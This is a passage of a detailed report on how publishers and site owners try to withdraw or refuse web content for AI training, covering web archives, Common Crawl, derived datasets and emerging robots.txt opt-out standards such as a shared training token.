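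This is the clearest precedent for deleting held copies, and Reddit has since arranged for similar notices to go to companies that license its posts for AI. But it works only where the holder has signed a contract and remains connected to the platform. Someone who scraped the same posts from X's public pages receives no notices. The author of a post is also not a party to the agreement between X and the developer, so if the developer doesn't answer a written request, the author probably has to rely on X to enforce the agreement.

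X's terms forbid developers to use posts to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model (a large general-purpose model), so the question of what deletion would mean for a trained model mostly does not arise. X makes an exception for Grok, its own group's AI model. The removal clause binds developers but not X, so it does not help a user whose deleted post was used to train Grok.

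## Web archives, public crawls and the datasets made from them

X can require developers to delete posts because they have accepted its terms. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, has no contract with the sites it copies, but for about 15 years it let site owners remove all past copies of a site from public view by editing one file.

The Internet Archive has collected web pages since 1996. Since 2001 anyone has been able to read them in the Wayback Machine, which shows a page as it was on each date a crawler captured it. By 2006 the collection held 60 billion pages from more than 50 million websites, according to *Written Response to Section 4, Section 108* (Kimpton, 2006), a submission on the Archive's behalf about copyright exceptions for libraries. Most of the pages came from crawls donated by the company Alexa Internet.

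### Hiding the past with robots.txt

In September 2002 lawyers for the Church of Scientology told the Internet Archive that the Church owned material in the Wayback Machine. The Archive removed the material and announced this in a forum post, *exclusions from the Wayback Machine* (Jeff, 2002). Several owners of the affected sites replied that they had written the pages themselves. The owner of xenu.net complained that the Wayback Machine now showed the site as removed at its author's request. Another owner pointed out that US law lets people contest a copyright takedown, and that the Archive had given the owners no chance to do so.

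That December, archivists and advisers met at the University of California, Berkeley, and drew up the Oakland Archive Policy, a set of recommendations for handling removal requests. Under the policy, the webmaster of a private site can remove its pages by changing robots.txt, which also proves control of the site. When someone else claims copyright, archivists should check whether the original pages have been taken down, comply if the claim seems valid, try to make the request public and notify the site's webmaster. They should generally refuse requests based only on objections to controversial content. These rules would have met most of the owners' complaints, though the policy does not mention Scientology.

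The Archive's own version of the robots.txt method required two lines:

```
User-agent: ia_archiver
Disallow: /
```

The owner then entered the site's address in an online form. The crawler stopped collecting the site, as it would have under Koster's 1994 standard. The Wayback Machine also hid everything it had already captured there, a retroactive effect that no other major use of robots.txt had.

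The Archive promised in its instructions to "remove all documents from your domain", but it hid the documents and kept them. inkdroid (2017), a blog by the web archivist Ed Summers, explained that the Wayback Machine used robots.txt to decide which of its captures people could view. Kimpton, too, wrote only of removing access. Hiding is therefore a partial withdrawal, since readers lose access to the copy but the holder keeps it and can show it again if the rules change.

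Kimpton reported that the system worked well and that most owners wanted to stay visible once they understood the copies were for a library.

### Why the Archive changed course

The method let whoever currently ran a domain decide whether its past pages stayed visible, though they often weren't entitled to. When a business closed and its domain lapsed, a company that trades in domain names might buy it, "park" it on a placeholder page and block all crawlers with a robots.txt file. The Wayback Machine then hid the defunct business's whole history. The Internet Archive's *Robots.txt meant for search engines don’t work well for web archives* (2017) reported that people complained about such disappearances almost daily. One commenter could no longer see their own old site because a cybersquatter had bought the address.

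Another of the Archive's reasons was that owners write robots.txt with search engines in mind. They exclude print versions and large files that search engines don't need but a complete snapshot should include.

By April 2017 the Archive had stopped consulting robots.txt when collecting or showing pages from US government and military sites. It reported no problems and planned to extend the change to other sites. Libraries that use Archive-It, the Archive's service for building their own collections, can also switch the rules off. Archive-It suggests its "Ignore Robots.txt" setting when contacting the site's owner is not an option.

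Summers thought the change was a step backwards and saw robots.txt as an imperfect but necessary part of a conversation between publishers and archives. Some commenters on the Archive's announcement proposed a compromise, in which the Archive would apply the robots.txt file in force on the day it captured a page. That would have stopped a later buyer of a domain from hiding its history, but it would also have stopped the original owner from withdrawing permission for pages already captured.

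Another commenter had relied on the old rule to keep a site out of view and was angry that the captures might now become public. If the Archive had deleted the captures, a change of policy could not have exposed them.

### How exclusion requests work now

A site owner who wants past captures hidden now has to email the Internet Archive. According to its page *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?*, the email should include the web addresses, the period to exclude and the period during which the owner controlled the site. Staff review the request but do not guarantee the outcome. Copyright claims and requests about intimate images follow separate procedures.

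According to the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request* form, control can mean having registered the domain, held the web hosting account, or held the social media account that posted the material. The applicant must have had that control during the relevant years. A blogger who gave up a domain in 2015 can ask to exclude captures from before then, but the domain's new owner cannot. The form also helps people who could not use robots.txt, since someone who posted on a social network can ask to exclude their own posts without the company's involvement. A request from someone who is only mentioned on a page will typically fail.

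The new rule is better at settling who may speak for a site, but it leaves withdrawal to the Internet Archive's discretion. Under the old rule, an owner did not have to give a reason. The Archive still offers only exclusion from the Wayback Machine and does not promise to erase the underlying files.

### Shutting out the Archive to keep out AI

Reddit restricted the Internet Archive's crawler in August 2025, telling The Verge that AI companies had scraped its data through the Wayback Machine. It also wanted the Archive to respect the removal of deleted posts. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) reported that The Guardian, The New York Times and the Financial Times had also limited access by January 2026 because they feared that AI companies would get their content through the Archive.

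The New York Times used technical barriers that go beyond robots.txt to block the Internet Archive's crawler, according to the EFF. The Guardian did not block the crawler. It excluded its content from the Archive's API, which lets programs request material in bulk, and had its articles filtered out of the Wayback Machine's interface, as WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) describes. Robert Hahn, The Guardian's head of business affairs and licensing, called the API "an obvious place" for AI businesses to plug in their machines, as quoted in Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*. The Times's method stops new copies from being made, while The Guardian's hides existing copies as well as new ones.

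*More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that 382 news sites, 342 of them local, had a robots.txt that disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Archive in May, up from 241 sites in January. The increase is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the May count covered more crawler names and included sites that the reporters had checked by hand.

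Some of these sites may not have blocked the Wayback Machine at all. Mark Graham, its director, told Deck and Tameez that it does not use the names ia_archiver, ia_archiverbot or ia_archiver-web.archive.org. In 2002 the Archive had told site owners to block ia_archiver, but by 2017 Graham was explaining that the name belonged to Alexa Internet. Deck and Tameez still counted blocks of ia_archiver-web.archive.org because publishers block it believing it is the Archive's. WIRED's figure of 23 major news sites is based on blocks of ia_archiverbot. Both counts are therefore better evidence of publishers' wish to block the Archive than of how much the Archive has lost.

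Graham replied in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* that the publishers' worries were "understandable, but unfounded", since the Archive limits request rates and watches for scraping. No news publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. But "unfounded" is too strong. In The Washington Post's 2023 analysis of C4, a training dataset that Google built from Common Crawl, the Wayback Machine's address ranked 187th among some 15 million sites. Reddit's complaint also suggests that the worries have some basis.

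A publisher's refusal does not carry over to archived copies of its pages. If a newspaper disallows an AI crawler, the rule covers only the newspaper's own server. A crawler that visits archive.org reads the Archive's robots.txt instead, and in January 2026 that file allowed all crawlers, with only a request that they behave responsibly. Nieman Lab quotes the designer Nick Heer, who observed that neither the scrapers nor the Archive apply the original site's rules to the archived page.

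Blocking the Archive harms its other users much more than AI developers, because anyone can download old news in bulk from Common Crawl for free. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter covering New York counties with little local news, wrote in a petition that the work depends on old articles from outlets that have closed.

### Common Crawl's permanent files

Common Crawl publishes a release every month or two. Its crawler, CCBot, works through a list of addresses and saves the HTML each server returns. Each release is a sample of the web, so a site may have thousands of pages in one and few in the next.

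Common Crawl saves pages in WARC files, a format that libraries also use for web archives. Each file is a long series of records, one for each server response. A recent release has about 90,000 such files, so the late 2023 release, with 3.35 billion pages, averaged about 37,000 pages per file. A separate index lists each page's file, the byte where its record starts and the record's length. A researcher who wants one page can look it up and fetch only those bytes.

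Because releases are permanent, two teams that download the same one a decade apart get identical data and can check each other's results, which researchers working from lists of X posts cannot do.

It also makes deletion awkward. If Common Crawl cut one record out of a file, every later record would move, and the index would point to the wrong places. Common Crawl says that it "cannot 'edit' those files after publication", but it could overwrite a record with blanks of the same length, or issue a new file with a new index. This would be a small job for a single recipe. For a large newspaper, with pages scattered through most of the files in most releases, it might mean rewriting much of the archive. Anyone who had already downloaded a file would still have the old version, and Common Crawl has no list of whom to tell because people can download without registering.

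### What publishers heard about removal

In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl had given AI companies a back door to paywalled journalism. Common Crawl states on its website that it does not go behind paywalls, as PPC Land notes. But some news sites send the whole article to every visitor and use a script to hide it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, doesn't run scripts, so it saves the full text. The statement is defensible in a narrow technical sense, since CCBot does not log in or break access controls, but a publisher reading it would still have expected its subscriber-only articles to be left out.

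More seriously, Reisner found that Common Crawl's files still contained articles it had reported removing. In December 2024, Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, that about half of its members' content was gone. Another publisher was told 50%, then 70%, then 80%. The storage records showed no sign that Common Crawl had altered its files since 2016. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes Reisner's charge that the foundation appeared to be lying to publishers and hiding what its archives held. Common Crawl's website search tool, for example, reported "no captures" for nytimes.com in releases that contained the paper's articles.

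Common Crawl denied the same day that it had lied. It said that it honours robots.txt, answers publishers honestly and, when a publisher asks for removal, starts a process that reflects "the technical design of our dataset". Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, said that it had always acted in good faith, PPC Land reported.

The two sides disagree about Common Crawl's honesty but hardly at all about the files. If Common Crawl cannot edit a published file, "removed" cannot have meant that the articles were gone from it. A publisher told that removal was 80% complete had good reason to think that most of them were. Whatever Common Crawl intended, its account of the format makes the percentages hard to defend.

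Removing a page from search also achieves far less at Common Crawl than at the Internet Archive. Most people read old pages through the Wayback Machine, so they can't read a page it won't show. But AI developers process Common Crawl's files whole and don't need the search tool.

The News/Media Alliance, a US trade group, complained that some members' content was still in Common Crawl's archive more than two and a half years after they had asked for its removal, according to Playwire, an advertising company. Common Crawl had launched an opt-out registry in 2025, but the Alliance objected that it contained no instruction to developers who use the archive. On 3 June 2026 another trade group, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter on behalf of members including the Associated Press, The New York Times and Bloomberg, as Digital Applied (2026) reports. The group demanded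 that Common Crawl stop collecting their protected articles and remove those it already had.

The Mozilla Foundation, which studied Common Crawl's role in AI, suggested that Common Crawl require AI builders to credit it when they use its data. The requirement would not delete any data, but content owners would learn which developers to approach.

### Why removal does not travel downstream

If Common Crawl rewrote its files, datasets already made from them would not change. Google's researchers built C4 from the April 2019 release. Their software read each page once, removed menus, fragments, duplicates and pages with too little text, and saved the rest to new files. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, later published its own reconstruction of C4, which anyone can download. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, released FineWeb, which it made in much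 the same way from 96 Common Crawl releases. Neither dataset updates automatically when Common Crawl changes, so a page deleted there would stay in them unless someone told their maintainers and the maintainers removed it.

The maintainers could fairly easily remove everything from a given site, because entries in both datasets carry the address of the original page. A developer can also check old entries against current refusals before training, as the makers of the Swiss model Apertus did. But filtering by address would miss the same article in a partner newspaper, because that copy has a different address. Maintainers also cannot remove entries from copies of the dataset that people have already downloaded.

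The terms of The Stack, a collection of openly licensed source code, are meant to extend removals to copies that people have already downloaded. BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, assembled the dataset mostly from public code on GitHub. Programmers can look up whether their code is included and ask for its removal, and BigCode then publishes a new version without it. Before downloading, users must agree to update their copy to the latest version that BigCode designates as usable. Anyone who shares the dataset must include the same terms and require recipients to accept them.

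The Stack's terms resemble X's agreement with its developers, in that the duty to delete comes from a contract that accompanies the data, but they are much weaker in practice. X can audit developers and cut off their supply of new posts, whereas a company that has downloaded The Stack already has everything it needs, and BigCode can hardly tell whether it has replaced the old version. The terms also apply only to copies of the dataset, so they don't require any change to a model trained on an earlier version. Still, users of The Stack have promised to follow removals, while people who download C4 make no such promise.

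### A dataset of links

CommonPool works differently. Its 12.8 billion entries pair captions with the web addresses of pictures, which each user fetches afresh.

When an owner deletes a picture, later users therefore can't download it, but people who already downloaded it still have it. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* found that about 9.8 million of the 12.8 million entries in the smallest edition still led to an image. Nearly a quarter had failed, though not necessarily because an owner had deleted the picture.

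A refusal in robots.txt has much less effect than deletion. The study's detailed results show that it found a rule for CCBot for 353,000 images, although its text calls them robots.txt files. The researchers retrieved only 81,273 robots.txt files, from the 50 image hosts that supplied the most English-language entries. Those files covered 1.13 million images, of which about 314,000 (28%) were on hosts that blocked CCBot completely.

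The researchers suspect that owners added these rules after Common Crawl's visit, but they call this a hypothesis. They did not compare the files with older versions, which might have settled the question. CommonPool's users do not download as CCBot, so only a rule that applies to all crawlers would cover them, and only if their software obeyed it. Among images on hosts with such a rule, 3.9% were on hosts that closed the whole site to them.

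Even a careful user of CommonPool cannot easily find out what an image's owner wanted, because the dataset gives the address of the image but not of the page where it appeared. Of the images from the 50 largest hosts, 27% come from content delivery networks, which store files for other sites. These networks' terms of service do not show what the photographer or the site that published the image wanted. By releasing links, the curators also avoid hosting anyone's images and pass the legal responsibility to users, who may assume that someone has already dealt with consent.

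### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

Even when a maintainer withdraws an entire dataset, its use can continue. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, after critics objected that those people had never agreed to the use of their photographs to train face recognition systems. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found that copies and cleaned-up derivatives were still available elsewhere and that researchers were still using them. Some of those researchers may not have known about the withdrawal, since a derivative can have a different name and host.

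Microsoft was in a stronger position than most website owners because it had created the dataset and controlled the official download. A newspaper that wants one article removed from C4 controls neither the dataset nor its download.

### One article from 2019 to 2026

Suppose a local newspaper publishes an article with a photograph in March 2019. CCBot and the Internet Archive capture the page that April and again in later years. C4 and FineWeb include the text, and CommonPool includes a link to the photograph. This history is fairly ordinary, but it isn't certain for any particular article, because releases are samples and filters drop many pages.

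In 2024 the newspaper adds rules to robots.txt that disallow CCBot, GPTBot (OpenAI's training crawler) and the Archive's crawler. It still allows Googlebot because it needs readers from Google Search. In 2026 it deletes the article and the photograph.

| Copy | After the 2024 block | After the 2026 deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Google's search listing | Stays | Goes once Googlebot next visits |
| Wayback Machine captures | Stay visible | Stay visible unless the Archive grants an exclusion |
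| Common Crawl's files from before the block | Stay | Stay |
| Text in C4 and FineWeb | Stays | Stays unless the maintainers drop it |
| C4 and FineWeb files that others have downloaded | Stay | Stay |
| CommonPool's link to the photograph | Works for downloaders that the site does not block | Fails |
| Photographs already downloaded through CommonPool | Stay | Stay |
| An AI company's own training dataset | Stays | Stays |
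| A model trained on the article | Does not change | Does not change |

Deleting the article does more than the block, because it breaks the link to the photograph and removes the article from Google, but neither step affects the text that AI developers already hold.

The block can also keep corrections out of the surviving copies. If the newspaper corrected an error in the article in 2025, the correction appears only on the live page, because crawlers that obey robots.txt no longer visit. The Wayback Machine and Common Crawl still have the version with the error, and once the newspaper deletes the page, those are the only public copies left.

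If the newspaper wants to go further, its best prospect is the Wayback Machine, because one organisation holds the captures, reviews requests and can hide the page from nearly everyone who would look for it. The newspaper can also write to Common Crawl, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute, each of which might drop the article from future releases. It has no way of finding out who has already downloaded the datasets.

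## From crawler names to a shared training opt-out

The rules Koster proposed in 1994 give a newspaper no way to appear in Google Search while keeping its articles out of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. A Disallow rule keeps a crawler from fetching a page, but a single fetch can serve both search and training. Since 2023, AI companies, publishers and standards engineers have tried several ways of using robots.txt to control how fetched pages are used.

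### Names that stand for a use

In August 2023 OpenAI introduced its training crawler, GPTBot, and let sites block it by name. The existing robots.txt rules were enough, because blocking GPTBot kept a site's pages out of OpenAI's own training crawl.

Google could not do the same, because it uses Googlebot's copies for both its search engine and its AI products. It instead introduced Google-Extended, a control on AI training that 9to5Google's *Google lets sites control whether they are used for Bard* (2023) reported on 28 September. Owners write Google-Extended on a User-agent line, although no crawler has that name. Googlebot fetches the page as before, and Google applies the rule when deciding how to use the copy.

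Compliance with a Google-Extended rule is harder to check than compliance with a GPTBot rule. If GPTBot requests a page that the owner has disallowed, the request shows up in the server's log. Google-Extended never makes a request, so the owner has to trust Google to follow the rule.

The name also covers more than the launch coverage suggested. In 2023, 9to5Google described it as a control on training Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini, and Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses. By June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*, it governed both the training of future Gemini models and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI. An owner who added the name in 2023 just to refuse training is therefore refusing grounding too.

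Maginative's *How to Block or Include Your Website Content in Microsoft Bing Chat* explained that Microsoft had extended the old noarchive and nocache page tags to control how Bing Chat and the company's model training could use a page. In late 2023, a site owner who wanted to refuse all three companies needed two groups in robots.txt and a tag on every page. Each new AI company could add another name to the list, and owners could not refuse a crawler by name if they had not heard of it.

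### Stating the use directly

In September 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, released Content Signals, a way to state permitted uses in robots.txt without naming anyone:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

Another signal, ai-input, covers grounding. An owner who omits a signal neither grants nor refuses the use it covers. Cloudflare also proposed the idea as an internet standard in the IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025).

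The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) is older. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, another web standards body, designed it for publishers who want to opt out of text and data mining under EU law. A site sets tdm-reservation to 1 to reserve its rights, and can add tdm-policy, the address of a page with its licensing terms. It can put these settings in a file at a fixed location, in a header that the server sends with each page, or in the page's code. Text and data mining covers far more than training chatbots, so an owner who wants to allow some kinds of mining has to say so in the policy.

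An owner could use all of these and still fail to reach a developer who reads none of them. *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) lists five requirements for a machine-readable preference: a program must be able to find, parse, interpret, act on and verify it. Content Signals and TDMRep are easy to parse, but a developer has to know they exist before looking for them.

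### The IETF's definitions

The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 to agree on one vocabulary, and expected to finish that September. But when the group called for final comments, several participants objected to the basic approach, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). They argued that AI is a technique, not a purpose, so refusing AI is a bit like refusing a programming language. Search engines, for instance, use AI throughout, including in parts publishers are happy with.

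The early definitions were open to this objection. In July 2025 Keller and Thomson (2025), in *AI Preference Vocabulary*, had defined AI training as processing data to find statistical trends in order to produce an AI system. On that definition, an owner who refused training would also have refused a spam filter. The editors then moved to categories based on purpose and have kept revising them. The August 2026 version had only two categories, for training and search. The September version has three, which apply to any "asset", meaning a digital file or stream such as a page or a photograph:

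| Category and label | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Training (train-ai) | "Using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model" | Training a model that only does other jobs, such as ranking or classifying |
| AI Use (ai-use) | Giving an asset to a generative model as input, as in grounding | Assets that the user supplies directly, and anything that counts as AI Training |
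| Search (search) | Applications that mainly select assets and send users to them, with a link to the original and excerpts that help users judge its relevance | Summaries |

The working group has not reached consensus on this text. One open question is whether a user who gives a chatbot a recipe's web address has supplied the recipe "directly". If so, the blogger's ai-use preference would not apply.

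An owner who allows the Search category also allows the search engine to train AI models on the page, provided that the models and their outputs are used only for the search application. Search takes priority where categories overlap, so a recipe blogger who writes "train-ai=n, search=y" opts the recipes out of training for a general chatbot but not for a model that ranks search results.

Each category is marked as allowed, disallowed or unknown for each asset. Owners write y for allowed and n for disallowed, and software treats almost anything else as unknown. A blogger who writes "train-ai=no" has therefore expressed no preference. If the blogger writes "Train-AI=n", the capital letters make the whole statement unreadable, including any search preference on the same line. The blogger would not get an error message. Cloudflare's "ai-train=no" uses a different label and a different value,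 so a program that reads only the IETF format would find no preference in it.

Several people may state conflicting preferences about the same asset. For example, a newspaper's robots.txt might allow training while a photographer has embedded a refusal in the file of a picture the newspaper published. Under Keller and Thomson's current draft, a recipient with no other way to resolve the conflict treats a use as "disallowed" if any statement disallows it, "allowed" if at least one statement allows it and none disallows it, and "unknown" otherwise. Robots.txt has the opposite rule for fetching, where an Allow rule overrides an equivalent Disallow rule.

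This lets the photographer refuse AI training even if the newspaper, which controls robots.txt, allows it, but only if the developer's software reads embedded metadata. Participants at the workshop that Nottingham and Krishnan describe pointed out that software often strips metadata to make files smaller.

Even a correctly written refusal binds its recipient only if something else, such as a contract or EU copyright law, requires compliance.

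### A refusal waits for the next fetch

A second draft covers how owners attach these preferences to pages. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, define a header that a server can send with each page, and a new Content-Usage line for robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /recipes/bread/ train-ai=y
```

With these lines the blogger lets every crawler fetch the whole site, refuses training in general and permits it for the bread recipes. As with Allow and Disallow, the rule with the longest matching path applies. Content-Usage lines apply only to pages the crawler may fetch.

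Section 3.3 of the draft bears most directly on withdrawal. A crawler applies the preferences in the robots.txt file that is current when it fetches a page. It may use a saved copy of that file up to 24 hours old. Later changes are not retroactive and take effect for a page only after the crawler has downloaded the new robots.txt and then fetched that page again.

Suppose that ExampleBot collects pages for a developer who honours every stated refusal, and that the blogger's robots.txt at first contains no preferences.

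- On 10 March 2026 ExampleBot fetches the soup recipe.
- At 09:00 on 1 June the blogger adds "Content-Usage: train-ai=n".
- At 15:00 the same day ExampleBot fetches the rye bread recipe, relying on the robots.txt that it saved at 20:00 on 31 May.
- On 3 June it downloads the new robots.txt and fetches the cake recipe.
- On 1 September the developer starts training a model on everything ExampleBot has collected.
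- On 20 October ExampleBot fetches the soup recipe again.

| Copy | Robots.txt that ExampleBot applied | Training preference on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, from 10 March | Old | Unknown |
| Rye bread, from 1 June | Old, saved the day before | Unknown |
| Cake, from 3 June | New | Disallowed |

Three months after the blogger refused, the developer can still train on the soup and rye bread recipes without going against any preference attached to them. The refusal reaches the soup recipe on 20 October, too late for this model but in time for the developer's next one. It is less clear whether the developer should then also drop the March copy. Illyes and Thomson attach a header's preference to the content of a particular response, not to the page in general, which suggests the March copy could keep its old status.

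The blogger could make things worse by also disallowing ExampleBot on 1 June. The crawler would then never fetch the soup recipe page again, so the new preference would never apply to the recipe. Owners who put a noindex tag on a page that robots.txt blocks make much the same mistake.

The rule lets a crawler's operator store each page's preference with the page instead of rechecking billions of addresses. It also avoids the trouble the Internet Archive had with lapsed domains, because a company that buys an old domain can't change the preferences on copies of the previous owner's pages. But it limits an owner who changes their mind to the weakest form of withdrawal, unless the developer chooses to recheck old copies, as the makers of Apertus did.

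### Between the crawl and the answer

Nottingham and Krishnan's report, which the Internet Architecture Board published as RFC 9969 in May 2026, calls a wider form of the same problem "crawl time vs. inference time". A crawler can read preferences when it fetches a page, but they are generally unavailable at inference, when the trained model produces an answer. Since nobody can tell which training pages a particular answer draws on, the model's operator would not know whose preferences to consult.

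Grounding is easier to control because the product uses identifiable pages for each answer and can leave out any whose owner has refused. If the blogger changes ai-use to n, the change can affect answers as soon as the product updates its copy, but changing train-ai to n can affect only models that a developer has yet to train.

Under section 3.3 of Keller and Thomson's draft, a developer that complies with training preferences would also have to pass on the preferences attached to the training data whenever it distributes the model. It could give the full range of those preferences or only indicate which uses of the model are consistent with them. The working group has not decided whether to keep this section.

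Passing on owners' preferences with a model makes sense where one company trains it and others build on it, because the later companies otherwise wouldn't know what owners wanted. But it is unclear how much they could do with the information. A developer who respected every refusal would not have trained on any pages marked "train-ai=n", so it would have none to report. Preferences about other uses would remain, but the recipient can't separate out the pages they apply to within the model. The information would also date from the original crawl, so it would miss later refusals.

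### One token for several companies

The shared signal that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed on 30 October 2026, while the working group was still arguing about definitions, is simpler. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had submitted the proposal to the IETF that day. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, adds no new kind of line to robots.txt. The owner writes an ordinary group, with a "policy token" where the crawler's name would normally go:

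```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /recipes/bread/
```

Here Disallow means "do not train on this" and Allow means "you may train on this". The blogger refuses training on the whole site except the bread recipes. The usual rule that the longest matching path takes precedence still applies. Kelley took the definition of training from Keller and Thomson's draft.

The format is a little odd for a practical reason. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) points out that Google's robots.txt software drops lines it does not recognise, so a crawler would ignore the Content-Usage line until its operator updated the software. Crawlers can already read a group with an unfamiliar name, and they skip it if it isn't meant for them. Kelley added the double underscore because some software matches names loosely and might otherwise mistake the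 token for a crawler.

The token does not affect fetching. A crawler that respects it can still request every page, so an owner who is worried about server load or wants to keep a training crawler away altogether still has to disallow or block the crawler.

A group addressed to all crawlers with an asterisk does not count as a group for the token. Under this proposal, a site that tells every crawler to stay away has therefore expressed no training preference, as Kessler (2026) points out in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*. Neither has any site whose robots.txt file predates the token. This makes little difference while crawlers obey the Disallow rule, but it matters for pages that developers already hold or get from someone else.

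### Where the companies differ

Although the four companies agreed on the wording, a site that adds the token will get different results from each.

| Company | Start | Effect of refusing with the token |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Refuses training. Grounding has a separate preference |
| Google | Early 2027 | Refuses training and grounding in Gemini Apps, unless the file has its own Google-Extended rule |
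| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Refuses training. Existing crawler rules still apply |
| Anthropic | No date | Refuses training |

*Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a post by John Mueller, according to which Google plans to treat the token as a refusal of Google-Extended. Google-Extended also covers grounding, so a newspaper that only wanted to refuse training would disappear from the web sources that Gemini Apps can use. It could prevent this with a separate group that allows Google-Extended, but Google would then treat it as allowing training too. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse training and still allow grounding.

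The token does not affect the AI-written answers in Google Search. In June 2026, Google began testing a separate opt-out for these answers in Search Console, its tool for site owners, after the UK's competition regulator required one. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* presented the opt-out as a response to publishers as well as regulators.

Microsoft has separate preferences for grounding and training. The grounding preference applies page by page and allows grounding unless the owner refuses. An owner can also let Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, use a page for grounding while refusing the grounding services that Microsoft sells to other businesses. A tag or header on a page can set that page's training preference and override robots.txt. Microsoft could therefore train on a page marked "allow" on a site that refuses training, whereas under Keller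 and Thomson's default rule the site's refusal would take precedence.

Microsoft is also retiring noarchive and nocache as AI controls. Sasson sets out the timetable:

- On 15 December 2026 sites that still use the tags can start recording a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools.
- On 1 February 2027 Microsoft starts reading the new preferences as it crawls.
- On 1 March 2027 the old tags stop counting as a refusal of training or grounding.

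A blogger who added noarchive in 2023 to keep recipes out of Microsoft's AI, and has not updated the tags since, will lose that protection in March, when Microsoft starts treating pages with no new preference as open to grounding. For owners who switch earlier, it is safest to convert every page at once, because once Microsoft finds a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on all the other pages.

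OpenAI will keep its existing crawler controls alongside the token but has not explained what happens if they conflict, for example if a site allows GPTBot but uses the token to refuse training. OpenAI's announcement also contains no promise about pages the company has already collected.

### Whether Anthropic honours it yet

Reports differ on whether Anthropic already follows the token. Citing The Verge, Owen (2026) wrote on 31 October in *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content* that only Anthropic honoured it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, quotes a more cautious message to the working group, in which Kelley wrote that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft" but gave no date for when it would be live. According to Sasson, Kelley added that support across Anthropic's services would take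 time.

A week later, Kessler found that none of the four companies had said the token was in effect. On 10 November, Abu-Fadel (2026) wrote in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Anthropic was "rolling out support now".

Kelley's message is the best evidence because it comes from the Anthropic engineer who wrote the proposal. It describes work in progress, which a news report could easily describe as "adopted". In mid-November Anthropic was probably still building support, and some services may have supported the token before others. A site that wants to refuse Anthropic should keep its rule for ClaudeBot, the company's training crawler, until Anthropic announces that the token works.

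### The case for the token and against it

The companies mainly argue that the token is convenient, because an owner no longer has to learn the name of every crawler and write a rule for each. Google also argues that it gives owners something useful now, while the working group continues to debate the rest of its vocabulary. Both points are fair. Refusing a use rather than a named crawler also covers any new crawler that a participating company launches, and the training definition is the part of the vocabulary closest to agreement.

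The proposal still has no formal standing. Cooper notes that it is one of more than 1,000 individual drafts that people submit to the IETF each year. The working group has adopted the drafts by Keller and Thomson and by Illyes and Thomson, but it had not yet considered Kelley's when the companies announced their support. Abu-Fadel reports that Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on standards, called the companies' approach "the antithesis" of the standards process. Springer also objects that training remains permitted unless a publisher opts out. An owner who leaves the token out has technically expressed no preference, but a company that already trains on such pages has no reason to stop.

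Cooper's stronger criticism is that the four companies left out a simple way for owners to write "search yes, AI training no". Google and Microsoft run almost the whole web search market, and the working group had mostly agreed on a definition of search. Cooper also argues that the industry's attention has moved from training to inference, which the token does not cover. A chatbot that reads a recipe blog to answer a question may well take more visitors from it than a model trained on the blog. Microsoft's grounding preference partly answers this criticism, but Google's plan to treat a training refusal as a grounding refusal makes the choice cruder.

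Meta has not committed to the token, though a spokesperson said the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences. Abu-Fadel also cites ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI crawlers on more than 50 publisher properties. ScalePost counted about a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers in 30 days, of which 0.15% were for robots.txt. This low share is not evidence that crawlers ignore the file. It amounts to about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 a day for each property, and a crawler needs to download the file only about once a day.

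Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents independent publishers, called the token "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying pages from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl. That missing promise is probably the most serious gap. A blogger who adds the token still has to disallow CCBot to keep new recipes out of Common Crawl's files. Common Crawl publishes the robots.txt files it collects, so a developer could look for the token there before training.

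## Who opts out, who decides, and whether crawlers obey

The shared token can keep pages out of training only if site owners use it and the companies follow it. Studies of earlier opt-outs have found that most sites have never used one, and that whether a crawler obeys depends largely on why it is fetching the page.

### The first surge

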